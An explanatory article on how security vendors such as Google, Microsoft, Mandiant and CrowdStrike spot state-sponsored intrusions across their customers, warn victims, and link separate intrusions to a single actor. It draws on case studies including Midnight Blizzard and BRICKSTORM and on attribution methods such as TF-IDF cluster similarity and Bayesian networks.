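# How security vendors detect state hackers across many customers and warn the targets

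## Security companies that watch many networks at once

Hackers who work for governments break into companies, ministries and private mailboxes to steal information, and they try to stay unnoticed for as long as they can. A handful of technology companies, usually called vendors, are well placed to catch these hackers because they run security products or online services for thousands of customers. These products and services constantly send the vendor records of activity, known as telemetry, from each customer. The vendor's analysts search the telemetry for signs of an attacker. When they find signs at a customer that has noticed nothing, they can warn it.

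A security vendor can compare activity across many networks, whereas an organisation can watch only its own. Suppose that a laptop in a foreign ministry connects to an unfamiliar server at night. The ministry's staff may well have a log of the connection, but no particular reason to pick it out from thousands of others that look equally odd and are mostly harmless. A vendor with software on laptops in several hundred organisations can check which other machines contacted that server. If all of them belong to three other foreign ministries, someone is probably using the server to spy on such ministries.

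Real operations can spread the evidence just as thinly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's unit for investigating break-ins, describes hackers who broke into a company that supplies software over the internet, and from there into a legal organisation and a government body in the United States. The hackers, whom Google's investigators tentatively link to a Chinese espionage group, were after files on national security and international trade. Each of the three organisations held part of the evidence, and the last in the chain had no access to the logs of the first.

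### Four kinds of company

Companies that make endpoint agents have the closest view of individual machines. An endpoint agent is software on a laptop or server that records programs, logins and connections and reports them to the vendor. Vendors call this type of product "endpoint detection and response" (EDR). CrowdStrike, an American security company, built its business on such an agent.

Mail and identity providers run mailboxes and check logins, often for an employer's whole staff. Microsoft does both. It also makes Windows, sells an endpoint agent, runs the Azure cloud service and employs its own investigators. Google runs Gmail and a cloud business, and has owned Mandiant since 2022.

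A mail provider can detect state hackers by looking at whom they target. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2012) pointed out that suspected state hackers use much the same methods as petty criminals, such as fraudulent emails and fake websites. But they choose their targets differently. A criminal emails millions of people, while a state may pick a short list of Tibetan activists, foreign correspondents in Shanghai and Western diplomats. No single recipient can see that list, but the company that delivers the mail can. Huntley (2019), who then led the Google team that tracks such hackers, wrote in *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* that Google was tracking more than 270 government-backed or otherwise targeted hacking groups from over 50 countries.

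Cloud hosts rent out computers and storage in their own data centres and keep records of how customers manage them. Amazon Web Services is the largest.

Incident responders, the firms that victims hire to investigate breaches of their networks, arrive later than the other kinds of security company. They copy disks and logs, work out how the intruders got in and what they took, and help remove the hackers from the network. Mandiant is one of the best-known incident responders, and CrowdStrike also does this work. From each job, the investigators bring back indicators of compromise, which are specific traces of an attack that they can look for at the next victim. Examples include the address of a server that the hackers used and the hash of a malicious file, a short string computed from the file's contents that serves as its fingerprint.

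Google's figures suggest how far a vendor can see beyond the victims that hire it. In 2025 the company opened files on 83 criminal and espionage campaigns, each a set of intrusions at several targets in pursuit of one objective, and counted affected organisations in 73 countries. Mandiant reports that it had investigated break-ins in only 35 of these campaigns, so Google must have learned of the remaining 48 through its other research.

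### How victims learn of a break-in

Mandiant has published figures since 2011 on who first discovered the intrusions it investigates. The latest, in the executive edition of its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), cover investigations from 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside entity told them in 34%, and the attackers revealed themselves in the other 14%, typically with a ransom note. The full edition also separates ransomware, where attackers encrypt the victim's files and demand payment, from other intrusions.

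| Mandiant's investigations | Victim found it | Outside entity told the victim | Attacker revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, 2024 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| All cases, 2025 | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Ransomware, 2025 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| All other cases, 2025 | 53% | 37% | 10% |

Mandiant's statistics include no figure for espionage alone. The last row is the closest, because state spies do not normally send ransom notes. The statistics also do not break down the outside entities, which include police forces, national computer emergency teams, security companies and industry partners, so the vendors' share of that 34% is unknown.

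Announcing the figures in *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, takes the rise from 43% to 52% in the share of cases that victims found themselves as a sign that organisations are getting a better view of their own networks. The evidence for this is thin. Victims found 62% of cases themselves in 2017 and only 37% in 2022, so the 2025 figure is well within the usual range. According to Mandiant, the victims' share rose from 41% to 60% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and from 31% to 49% in Asia-Pacific, but fell to about half in the Americas. Changes of almost 20 points in a single year look more like a change in the mix of cases than a change in skill. The longer trend is much harder to doubt, since victims found only 6% of cases themselves in 2011.

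Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days between an intrusion and its detection. The median was 14 days in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024 and 416 in 2011. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Koreans taking remote IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant attributes the increase from 2024 largely to these two kinds of case, and notes that the intruders often stayed on devices at the edge of the network that don't send standard telemetry. One Iranian espionage group kept its access to organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for periods ranging from months to more than two years.

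When victims found the intruder themselves, the intruder had been in the network for a median of 9 days. When an outsider had to tell them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 the year before. Outsiders are left with the intruders that got past the victim's own defences, and those cases would probably last longer whoever ended them, so the gap does not show that vendors and police are slow. Still, an organisation that relies on outside warnings should expect hackers to have been in its network for some weeks before it is warned.

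Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on incidents in 2025, but all these figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and that the victim then brought in Mandiant to investigate. The median of 122 days for espionage therefore leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, however long they have lasted, and is probably too low for espionage in general.

It is harder to tell which way the sample distorts the discovery figures. A company with a strong security team may catch and remove an intruder without outside help, which would leave Mandiant with too few cases that victims found themselves. But the sample also misses any company that locks an account after a warning from Microsoft and does nothing more, as well as most private individuals whose mailboxes a government wants to read. A better measure would be the share of all state intrusions that a vendor spotted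 first, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many intrusions remain undiscovered.

### The first direct warnings

Vendors could recognise suspected state hackers in their customers' accounts for some time before they routinely told those customers. One example is Microsoft's handling of an attack on Hotmail, its free mail service. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Reuters' *Former Employees Say Microsoft Failed to Warn Victims of Chinese Email Hack* (2015).

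In May 2011 the security company Trend Micro announced that it had found an email, sent to someone in Taiwan, that contained a small program. The program exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's web pages and made Hotmail secretly forward all of the recipient's incoming mail to the attacker. Trend Micro found more than a thousand victims. Microsoft fixed the flaw and started its own investigation. Two former employees told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that the investigation traced some of the interception back to July 2009. The victims included Uighur and Tibetan leaders, Japanese and African diplomats, and human rights lawyers. Former employees said Microsoft's experts concluded that the Chinese authorities were responsible.

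The company debated what to tell these people, and the debate reached its top security official and its general counsel. It then made the victims choose new passwords without saying why. The former employees thought the hackers probably had access to some of the victims' computers by then and could see the new passwords as they were typed. Most of the five victims Reuters interviewed remembered the reset, but none had taken it as a sign that anyone had read their mail. "I thought it was normal, everybody gets it," said one, a Uighur émigré in Europe.

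Microsoft defended the decision, saying that the attacks had come from more than one country, that neither it nor the US government had identified the attackers, and that it had believed a forced reset was the fastest way to secure the accounts. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that executives had also feared angering the Chinese government. But a password reset without an explanation was of little use to dissidents, who needed to know that someone had been reading their messages and might have had contacts in China to warn.

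On 5 June 2012, Google began warning users whom it believed state-sponsored attackers might be targeting. In *Security warnings for suspected state-sponsored attacks* (2012), it stressed that the warning meant a user might be a target, for example of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords), and not necessarily that anyone had hijacked the account. It advised these users to take steps at once, such as setting a unique password and turning on two-step verification. Google would not explain how it knew that a state was involved, saying the details would help the attackers. It mentioned only its own analysis and reports from victims. By October, tens of thousands of users had seen the warning, according to Shetty's *Google issues more "state-sponsored attack" warnings* (2012), which relied on a New York Times blog.

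Other companies took longer to warn users explicitly about government hackers. Yahoo and Facebook had sent general warnings about hacking for several years, including when they mainly suspected a government. In about the second half of 2015, they and Twitter announced that they would start telling users of that suspicion. Microsoft followed on 30 December 2015, after Reuters had repeatedly asked it for comment on the Hotmail affair. The company declined to say how much the coming exposure had influenced its decision.

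In *Additional steps to help keep your personal information secure* (2015), Microsoft announced a new policy of notifying users if it believed that someone working for a nation state had targeted or compromised their account. It said such attacks were likely to be more sophisticated or more sustained than those of ordinary criminals. Like Google, it would not disclose details of the attackers or their methods. Microsoft also wrote that it already notified users when it believed that a third party had targeted or compromised their accounts, but the Hotmail victims of 2011 had not received even this general notice.

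Warnings of this sort soon became routine at Google. From July to September 2019, the company sent more than 12,000 of them to users in 149 countries. That was within 10% of the number sent in the same months of 2017 and 2018. Huntley wrote that over 90% of the recipients had been targeted by emails designed to steal their passwords or other login details.

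## What each kind of vendor can see, and what it cannot

What a vendor can notice depends on the records it holds. Google bases its warnings to mailbox owners on the traces people leave when they use its services. A company that sells endpoint agents has quite different records, and an incident responder has different ones again.

| Source of evidence | What it contains | Who holds it | What it misses |
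|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent | Programs, logins and connections on a laptop or server | The agent's vendor | Devices that cannot run the agent |
| Mail and login service | Senders, recipients, attachments, sign-ins | The provider | Messages sent through other services |
| Cloud administration log | Actions such as copying a disk or changing a permission | The cloud host and the customer | What programs do inside the rented machines |
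| Decoys and internet scans | Attacks on the decoy; how reachable servers respond | Whoever runs them | Anything behind a firewall |
| Upload site | Files and links that somebody submits | The site and its subscribers | Whatever nobody submits |
| Incident response | Disks, memory, logs and backups | The victim and its investigators | Victims that never call; logs already deleted |

### Laptops and servers

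When someone opens an attachment, an endpoint agent records which program opened the file, which other programs it started, what they all wrote to the disk and which internet addresses they contacted. The agent sends these records to the vendor's data centres almost immediately, so the vendor still has a copy if an intruder later wipes the laptop.

CrowdStrike calls its agent Falcon and collects its records in a database named Threat Graph. The database represents programs, files, machines and addresses as points, and the actions that connect them as lines. A CrowdStrike analyst who starts from a suspicious address can follow the lines to the machines that contacted it, at any customer. Microsoft's equivalent is Defender for Endpoint. Microsoft can combine that product's records with those from its mail service.

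A vendor can search these records only if it still has them. How long vendors keep telemetry depends on the product and the contract, and some charge extra for fuller logs or longer storage. Mandiant treats 90 days as the standard period for logs that organisations keep themselves, but recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year.

### One phishing campaign, seen from below and from above

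On 22 October 2024, Microsoft noticed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard was sending phishing emails to thousands of people in more than 100 organisations. The American and British governments say the group belongs to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The recipients worked for government agencies, universities, defence bodies and non-governmental organisations in dozens of countries, particularly in Europe, Australia and Japan.

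One target might be an official in a European defence ministry. She gets an email about Amazon's cloud service or about Zero Trust, a security method her IT department has probably mentioned. The sender's address is genuine and belongs to an ordinary organisation, because the hackers used addresses they had gathered in earlier break-ins. In some of the emails, the sender claims to work for Microsoft. The attachment, with a name like "Zero Trust Architecture Configuration", is a digitally signed settings file for Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for working on a distant computer.

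If she opens the file, her computer connects to a server the hackers control and gives it access to her hard disks, network drives, clipboard and smart cards. The hackers can then read her files, or plant a program in a folder from which Windows starts programs automatically.

Even if the official is suspicious, she has only one odd email to examine, with one sender and one attachment. Her ministry's security team can check whether colleagues received something similar, but it cannot look into the mailboxes of a university in Japan.

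Microsoft could compare the emails. The indicators it published include five sender domains, 14 file names and well over a hundred addresses for the hackers' servers. Many of these addresses imitate a public body, such as the Dutch defence ministry, the Swedish Government Offices, the Italian presidency or NATO. The official might have seen one of these addresses, but together they come close to a list of the people the hackers hoped to fool.

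Microsoft then published searches that customers could run on their own records. One lists everybody in the organisation who received mail from the five domains. Another looks for an email with a Remote Desktop file, followed by a Remote Desktop connection from the recipient's computer to the internet, which suggests that the recipient opened the attachment. That search needs mail and endpoint records in one place, so a customer that gets its mail from Microsoft and its endpoint agent from a competitor cannot run it as written. Microsoft also said that it was directly notifying customers the group had targeted or compromised.

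Microsoft could count only the emails and machines it had records of. Amazon and Ukraine's government computer emergency team both reported overlapping activity, so the campaign was probably larger than Microsoft counted. It was also easy to detect across many customers because it involved thousands of similar emails.

### Stolen accounts and ordinary tools

Cloud services have an administrative layer, the control plane, where customers create machines, manage storage and grant permissions. The provider logs these actions, along with the account used and the address it connected from. The log is much less useful when the intruder has an administrator's password, because most entries look like normal administrative work.

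Help Net Security's *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (2026) describes an attack reported by Google's threat researchers. The hackers belonged to a group that Google calls COLD RELIC, which the US Department of Justice says is part of the FSB, Russia's security service. They had the password to the most powerful account in an organisation's Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for employers. They connected through a home internet line near the victim so that their location would not look odd, then sent login approval requests to the account holder until the person accepted one.

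From that point the hackers used Google's own features. They downloaded everything in the organisation's cloud drive, exported the staff list and began exporting all of the organisation's data. They searched the audit logs to find out what the defenders could see, and changed or deleted security alerts. They also registered their own passkeys, which are used in place of passwords and kept working after the organisation reset its passwords. They stayed for several months.

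An endpoint agent would have helped little here, because the hackers could do all of this from their own computers. Google presumably had records of most of it, yet the intrusion lasted for months. So a vendor may hold evidence of a break-in for a long time without anyone recognising it.

Some employees had also kept passwords in the cloud drive, and the hackers used these to get into the employees' personal accounts, which employers do not normally monitor. The company that runs such an account may be able to spot the intruder, but it would have to connect a private mailbox with a break-in at the owner's workplace.

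In 2026 someone posing as an employee of this organisation contacted a person at another American organisation through an encrypted messaging app, so no mail provider handled the approach. The conversation led to a phishing link that stole logins for Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. One victim's stolen account was with Google and the other's with Microsoft, so neither company could have matched the two intrusions from its own login records.

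Google connected the two intrusions through a link on VirusTotal, a website it owns. Anyone can submit a file or link to VirusTotal, which checks it with dozens of security products. Subscribers can then search what others have submitted. In June 2026 someone submitted a link from the second intrusion, and part of the address referred to the first victim. COLD RELIC often labels its links this way. If it didn't, or if nobody had submitted the link, Google might well have missed the connection.

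### Decoys and scans

Vendors can also collect evidence even when the victim is not a customer. A decoy server, or honeypot, has no legitimate users, so nearly everyone who connects to it is scanning the internet or attacking. A decoy that imitates a particular make of firewall can record a new attack on that firewall before any customer reports one.

An internet-wide scanning company contacts every address it can reach and records what software responds and how it is set up. An analyst who knows one of the hackers' servers can search these records for others with the same unusual settings.

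Both methods are good at catching hackers who attack in bulk or reuse their equipment. They are much less likely to catch a group that picks a few targets and prepares a separate server for each. Decoys also do not show what happens inside a real victim's network after the break-in.

### Devices that cannot run an agent

Edge devices are the firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar appliances at the border of a network. Many run software that only the manufacturer can change, and customers usually cannot install an endpoint agent on them. In SC Media's *F5 BIG-IP malware hides web shells in memory to evade detection*, John Strand, who owns a security company, says that few EDR products would run on such an appliance and show defenders as much as they expect to see on a desktop. Sophos found the malware in that case on F5 remote-access appliances. It kept its malicious code in memory,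 so someone checking the files on disk would have found nothing wrong.

An intruder on an edge device may not need malware. Mandiant describes hackers who used the devices' built-in traffic recording to collect passwords that other systems had sent unencrypted. The devices have little storage, so evidence can disappear before an investigator gets to it.

Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) describes a campaign linked to China that took control of 25 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The hackers then stole passwords from the servers that manage logins on the networks behind those firewalls. Dream, the company that discovered the campaign, found the hackers' target lists, logs and about 40 scripts.

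Hypervisors are a similar blind spot. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, and many companies run most of their servers as virtual machines. An agent inside a virtual machine records what happens in that machine, but it cannot record what an intruder does in the hypervisor underneath, which standard agents often do not support. VMware's hypervisor is ESXi, which administrators control through a server called vCenter.

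### BRICKSTORM

From March 2025, Mandiant investigated a series of break-ins at American organisations in which the intruders had used the same backdoor, a program that gives hidden access to a system. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) published the findings that September in *Another BRICKSTORM*. The most notable victims were in legal services, technology, online software and outsourced business services. A break-in at either of the last two kinds of company can give intruders access to its customers' networks. Google attributes the intrusions to a group it then called UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all with suspected links to China.

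The hackers put BRICKSTORM on appliances that could not run an endpoint agent. They then logged in to vCenter with valid passwords, which they had probably captured on those appliances. In at least two cases, they used vCenter to copy the virtual machines that held the organisation's most valuable secrets, such as password vaults and domain controllers (the servers that check logins on a Windows network).

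The original machines probably had security software, and the copies would have had it too. But the hackers never switched the copies on, so the software never ran. They could open a copy's disk as an extra drive and take the password database. They usually deleted the copy afterwards. A vCenter log from one victim shows them copying a domain controller and deleting the copy 28 minutes later.

The hackers also read the mailboxes of developers, administrators and people whose work related to China's economic or intelligence interests, using Microsoft 365 applications that had permission to open any mailbox. In several cases they downloaded source code from internal repositories. BRICKSTORM relayed their traffic, so their connections to internal systems came from an appliance that belonged on the network.

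The hackers had been in the network for an average of 393 days before anyone discovered them. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days would by then have lost the records of roughly the first ten months. In many cases, investigators could not establish how the hackers had got in. The 393-day figure is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise, so it is not comparable with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage in general.

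Comparing victims helped less than usual. Mandiant never saw the hackers reuse a malware file or control server domain across victims, so a list of file hashes and domains from one victim was of little use at another. The hackers also ran some of the control servers on Cloudflare and Heroku, hosting services with many legitimate customers. At one organisation, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had started and set it to stay silent until a date months away.

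Searching for patterns in the code did work. Analysts write these patterns as YARA rules, a standard format for describing the contents of a type of malicious file. A rule can match many versions of a program, whereas a hash matches only one exact file. Several of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by running such rules on their backups. In some cases the hackers had already removed it from the live system, and investigators found it only in a backup.

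Mandiant also published a checklist of nine searches for organisations that wanted to look for these hackers. It gives a rough idea of how little of the evidence reaches vendors automatically:

- Two searches can use endpoint telemetry. One of them looks for appliances that log in to Windows computers, which they should rarely do.
- One uses the audit log of Microsoft 365.
- Six need backups, network records or VMware logs, which generally stay with the organisation unless it sends them elsewhere.

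An endpoint vendor could still see part of these intrusions, because its agents could record the hackers logging in to a Windows server from an appliance. But an analyst would have had to recognise that one login as strange, even though the hackers were using a valid password.

#### Other victims

CrowdStrike found the same malware at about the same time. According to Digital Terminal's *CrowdStrike Unveils WARP PANDA, a Sophisticated China-Nexus Threat Actor*, CrowdStrike identified several intrusions in the summer of 2025 at American legal, technology and manufacturing companies. In one intrusion, the hackers had been inside since late 2023.

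The security company Volexity found another case in September 2025 while responding to an incident. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the hackers had broken in at least 18 months earlier and had put BRICKSTORM on a file storage appliance. They connected to the victim's Microsoft 365 accounts through this appliance, so their logins looked like normal traffic from the victim's own network and got past rules that restrict who may sign in.

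Volexity removed the hackers, but they came back with stolen administrator passwords. Volexity later found that they had also infected a firewall at the company that managed the victim's IT, and believes this is how they first reached the victim. No sensor in the victim's own network would have covered that firewall.

Governments found cases too. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber centre, says the victims were mainly in government services and information technology. CISA investigated one victim, where the hackers got into a web server on 11 April 2024 and copied a domain controller's password database the same day. The next day they copied a second database, which gave them an outside IT provider's login, and they used that login to reach vCenter. They kept their access until at least 3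 September 2025, nearly 17 months later.

When the first findings came out, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told The Stack he expected many organisations that searched for the group to find it had been in their networks for some time. Later cases fit that prediction, but they do not show how many organisations searched and found nothing.

#### What came out in 2026

*From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, February 2026) described another suspected Chinese group that had been exploiting a flaw in a Dell recovery product for virtual machines since at least mid-2024. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were exploiting it before Dell had a fix. Google's researchers learned of it from incident response work, after the hackers had been using it for well over a year.

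Keeping hypervisor logs for longer would not always have helped victims, because the logs could contain little about the intrusion. According to Help Net Security, CrowdStrike found that the BRICKSTORM hackers it tracks as Warp Panda had exploited a flaw in VMware's hypervisor that greatly reduced the audit trail. Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed the flaw in July 2026.

UNC5221, which Google now calls ARMORY CASTLE, turned up again in the autumn in BeyondTrust appliances, which IT departments use to repair computers remotely. Greig (2026), in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day*, reports that the company got its first hint of the flaw on 27 September, after news of an attack on another manufacturer's edge devices. Mandiant also warned it of a possible problem. BeyondTrust's engineers then traced the flaw to an attack on 29 August. The hackers had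 found a way to take all the passwords and other login credentials stored on an appliance.

In the same campaign, the group exploited a zero-day in vCenter, the server from which administrators control VMware's hypervisors, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) described on 19 November. Network Security Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit Critical VMware vCenter Zero-Day to Gain Admin Access* (2026) dates the first attacks to early September. The flaw let the hackers act as an administrator without a password. One of their backdoors received commands through Slack, the workplace chat service, whose traffic might look normal from an office laptop but would be unusual from a VMware server.

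The autumn attacks came to light within weeks or a few months, far sooner than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Investigators may have got better at checking appliances after 2025, or these may be the attacks that were easier to find.

### Why market share says little about coverage

A vendor's share of the market for endpoint products is a poor guide to how much state hacking it can see. Market share usually measures revenue or the number of protected devices, so a large bank counts for far more than a human rights group with ten laptops, even though a foreign intelligence service may be much more interested in the human rights group.

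A vendor also may not cover a customer's whole network. Organisations have machines without an agent, sometimes because nobody remembers they exist. Yoder and colleagues recommend scanning the network for active addresses that do not appear in the EDR system. They say such a scan may find, among other things, appliances that somebody was supposed to retire but didn't.

A vendor is also more likely to recognise an attacker in several places when the campaign is large, because at least two of the victims must be its customers. Suppose it protects one organisation in five, and the hackers choose their victims without regard to which security product they use. If they break into three organisations, the chance that at least two are customers is about 10%. If they break into 20, it is about 93%. For a campaign like Midnight Blizzard's, with more than 100 organisations, it is practically certain.

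In practice, hackers do not choose victims at random. Victims in one country or profession may favour the same products, so a vendor's chance of seeing an attack can be much higher or lower than its market share implies. A small vendor that protects most of the law firms in Washington could have a better chance of spotting a spy who collects legal files than a company with ten times as many customers. Some attackers also check which security product a machine runs before they continue. The calculation also assumes that the vendor's sensors detect every intrusion at a customer, which they did not do with BRICKSTORM.

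## How separate intrusions are recognised as the work of one actor

Having several victims among its customers helps a vendor only if its analysts notice that the same hackers broke into all of them. The hackers do not identify themselves, so the analysts must judge which intrusions belong together from the traces left by each one.

### From the first trace to a name

An analyst begins with a single intrusion and records whatever plainly belongs to it, including the phishing email, the server that sent it, the malicious file, the accounts the hackers used and the hours they worked. Many analysts organise these traces with the Diamond Model, devised by Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz. It treats each step of an intrusion as an event with four features: the adversary, the infrastructure (such as a rented server), the capability (such as a backdoor) and the victim. The adversary is usually unknown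 at first, but an analyst who has the backdoor can look for other servers that control it.

The analyst then opens an activity cluster, a set of intrusions that she believes one actor carried out. A cluster may start with a single intrusion. Mandiant opens a new one whenever its analysts cannot confidently link new activity to a group they already track. It labels the cluster UNC, for "uncategorized", followed by a number, as in UNC5221, the main suspect in the BRICKSTORM break-ins.

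Next she compares the new cluster with the older ones. She merges clusters if she can prove a link, but if she only suspects one, she keeps them separate and records the suspicion. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* describes three grades for such links. "Confirmed" means full confidence that the activity belongs to the group, "suspected" means high or moderate confidence, and "possible association" means low confidence. Customers who look up a group see the confirmed and suspected activity by default, with possible associations greyed out. They also see a timeline of earlier clusters that Google has merged into the group, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Curated Threat Actors*.

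Analysts give a cluster of intrusions a permanent name last, if at all. Berninger's *Going ATOMIC* (2019) explained that a cluster "graduates" only when analysts understand how the hackers operate in every phase of an attack and have tied them to a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. For many years, Mandiant then gave the group a name made up of a prefix and a number, using APT ("advanced persistent threat") for state groups and FIN for criminal ones.

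Microsoft works in much the same way. It labels a new cluster Storm, or DEV before April 2023, followed by four digits. According to Microsoft (2023), analysts try to learn the hackers' infrastructure, tools, victims and motive, and replace the Storm label once they have high confidence in the actor's origin or identity. They may also merge the cluster into a group that already has a name, or combine several Storm clusters into a new one. Some Storm labels last indefinitely. Microsoft uses Storm labels for governments, criminals and companies that sell spyware, so a customer who reads "Storm-0257" in an alert cannot tell from the label which of these is involved.

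Other companies have written their rules down too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, scores each piece of evidence for the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. According to Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework*, analysts at Trend Micro use a temporary stage between forming a cluster and naming a group, partly to avoid names that change or are based more on hype than on evidence.

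Most clusters never get a permanent name. Mandiant started tracking 661 in 2025, bringing its total to more than 5,000. Its investigators encountered 288 groups in victims' networks that year, and 205 of them were new. A group counts as new if nobody could confidently tie its activity to an older cluster, so some of the 205 are probably old groups with new tools. The investigators did not know what the hackers were after in 37% of the 288 groups.

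Analysts may name a group without knowing who its members are. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, separate three levels of work: linking the traces, describing the group's habits and abilities, and identifying the person or government behind it. Each level takes more staff and better data than the one before. They argue that a small organisation that only wants to block the hackers may never need to go beyond linking traces. A government considering sanctions needs to go further.

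### Scoring how alike two clusters are

With 5,000 clusters there are about 12.5 million possible pairs, far too many for people to check. FireEye, which owned Mandiant in 2019, therefore built software to suggest pairs worth a closer look. Berninger describes how it works.

For every cluster, the software starts from a summary of what analysts have recorded, divided into topics such as malware, infrastructure and methods of communication. Within each topic it lists the traits and how often analysts recorded them. It then calculates a weight for each trait:

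*weight = (records of this trait ÷ all records in the topic for this cluster) × ln(all clusters ÷ clusters with this trait)*

The first factor is high when the hackers use something often, and the second is high when few other clusters have that trait. A trait that every cluster shares has a weight of zero, because the natural logarithm of 1, ln(1), is zero. Programmers have long used this formula, known as TF-IDF, to sort books and web pages by subject.

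The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights. It multiplies the clusters' weights for each trait, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 0 if the clusters share no traits and 1 if they have the same traits in the same proportions. The amount of evidence makes no difference by itself, so a small new cluster can closely match a group that analysts have studied for years.

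To see what the weighting does, suppose a vendor has 1,000 clusters. The ones we compare have two traits each, all in the same topic, and analysts recorded each trait once. The first factor is then the same for every trait and cancels out.

| Trait | Clusters that have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A common password-stealing tool | 400 | ln(1000/400) = 0.92 |
| An unusual way of hiding files | 50 | ln(1000/50) = 3.00 |
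| A rare backdoor | 2 | ln(1000/2) = 6.21 |

Suppose first that two clusters share only the common tool, and that each also has a rare backdoor the other lacks. Using unrounded weights, their similarity is

*0.92² ÷ (0.92² + 6.21²) = 0.84 ÷ 39.46 = 0.02.*

Now take two clusters that share the rare backdoor. One also has the common tool and the other has the unusual way of hiding files. Their similarity is

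*6.21² ÷ (√(0.92² + 6.21²) × √(6.21² + 3.00²)) = 38.62 ÷ (6.28 × 6.90) = 0.89.*

In each pair, the clusters share one trait out of two, so both pairs would score 0.5 if every trait counted equally. With the weights, an analyst would look at the second pair and ignore the first.

The score depends on which other clusters the vendor has found. If the vendor later learns that the backdoor was for sale and that 200 clusters have it, the backdoor's weight falls to 1.61 and the second pair's similarity drops to about 0.41. Until the vendor finds those other clusters, the software will keep suggesting a match.

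FireEye calculated a similarity for each topic and then had to combine the results. A plain average did not satisfy the analysts, who felt that malware and methods should count for more than a server's location or the victim's industry. Nobody could agree on objective weights, so the team decided to learn them from examples. Because analysts had properly examined only a tiny fraction of all pairs, the team made thousands of fake clusters by drawing traits at random from well-known groups. Two fakes counted as a match if they were drawn from the same group. A regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a formula to examples, then found the topic weights that best separated the matches from the rest.

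FireEye put the software into use in December 2018. Berninger credits it with helping to find or justify dozens of merges, and lists how the team measured its accuracy, but gives no results. Even a very good result on the fake clusters would be hard to interpret, because they came from groups that analysts had already put together. If the analysts had mistakenly combined two actors, the software learned the same mistake. Random samples of one group's traits are also likely to resemble each other more than operations the group carried out several years apart. Berninger acknowledges a related weakness, which is that the software had the date when an analyst recorded something but often not the date when the hackers did it.

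University researchers have built similar tools. Saha, Blasco and colleagues (2024) describe theirs in *ADAPT it! Automating APT Campaign and Group Attribution*. After standardising the groups' names, they tested it on 6,134 samples from 92 groups, including programs and documents. They concluded that it effectively sorted the samples into campaigns and linked the campaigns to groups. A tool that compares files would have had little to compare when COLD RELIC took over a Google Workspace account and used Google's own features.

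### Recognising an actor during an attack

FireEye's software compares clusters that analysts have already assembled. Microsoft's 2021 article *Automating threat actor tracking* describes a model that estimates which known group is behind an attack while the attack is going on. It bases the estimate on the hackers' techniques, such as scanning the network or disabling antivirus software, which it sorts according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques. Broad categories would not distinguish between groups, while very specific ones, such as a particular file hash, would stop matching a group as soon as it changed the file.

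One technique is rarely enough to identify a group, so the model combines several. For example, suppose that group X is behind 2% of the intrusions a vendor sees. X copies a certain set of tools to the victim's computer in 60% of its intrusions, and other hackers do so in 5% of theirs. If the vendor sees those tools, the probability that X is responsible rises from 2% to about 20%. X also disables the antivirus software in 80% of its intrusions, compared with 20% for other hackers. If the two observations were independent, seeing both would raise the probability to about 49%.

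But the observations may not be independent. If the tools disable the antivirus software automatically, anyone who uses a copy of them will disable it too. The second observation then adds nothing, and the correct probability is still about 20%.

Microsoft's model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events that affect each other's probability. Let Y be whether a particular group is responsible, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the techniques, each of which is 1 if the vendor has observed it and 0 if not. The model calculates the probability of any combination as

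*P(X₁, …, Xₙ, Y) = P(Y | parents of Y) × P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).*

An event's "parents" are the events with arrows pointing to it, and the vertical bar means "given". In the example, an arrow from the tools to the disabled antivirus software would prevent the model from counting the same evidence twice. Microsoft's analysts draw many of the arrows themselves and make initial estimates of each connection's strength, because there are few past attacks to learn from. The model then adjusts the estimates as new attacks come in. It can also skip techniques that nobody could confirm, and predict which technique is likely to come next.

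In Microsoft's one example, the attackers got into a computer through Remote Desktop, copied some tools to it and began to run them. Two minutes into the attack, the model reached its threshold for alerting an analyst to a suspected ransomware group. The analysts confirmed the finding and warned the customer, which stopped the attackers before they could encrypt anything.

This is a good result, but it is a single case that Microsoft chose. The company did not publish how often the model identified the wrong group or missed the right one. Ransomware gangs also tend to be noisy and in a hurry, whereas a spy who logs in with a valid password from a firewall leaves very little evidence for such a model to use.

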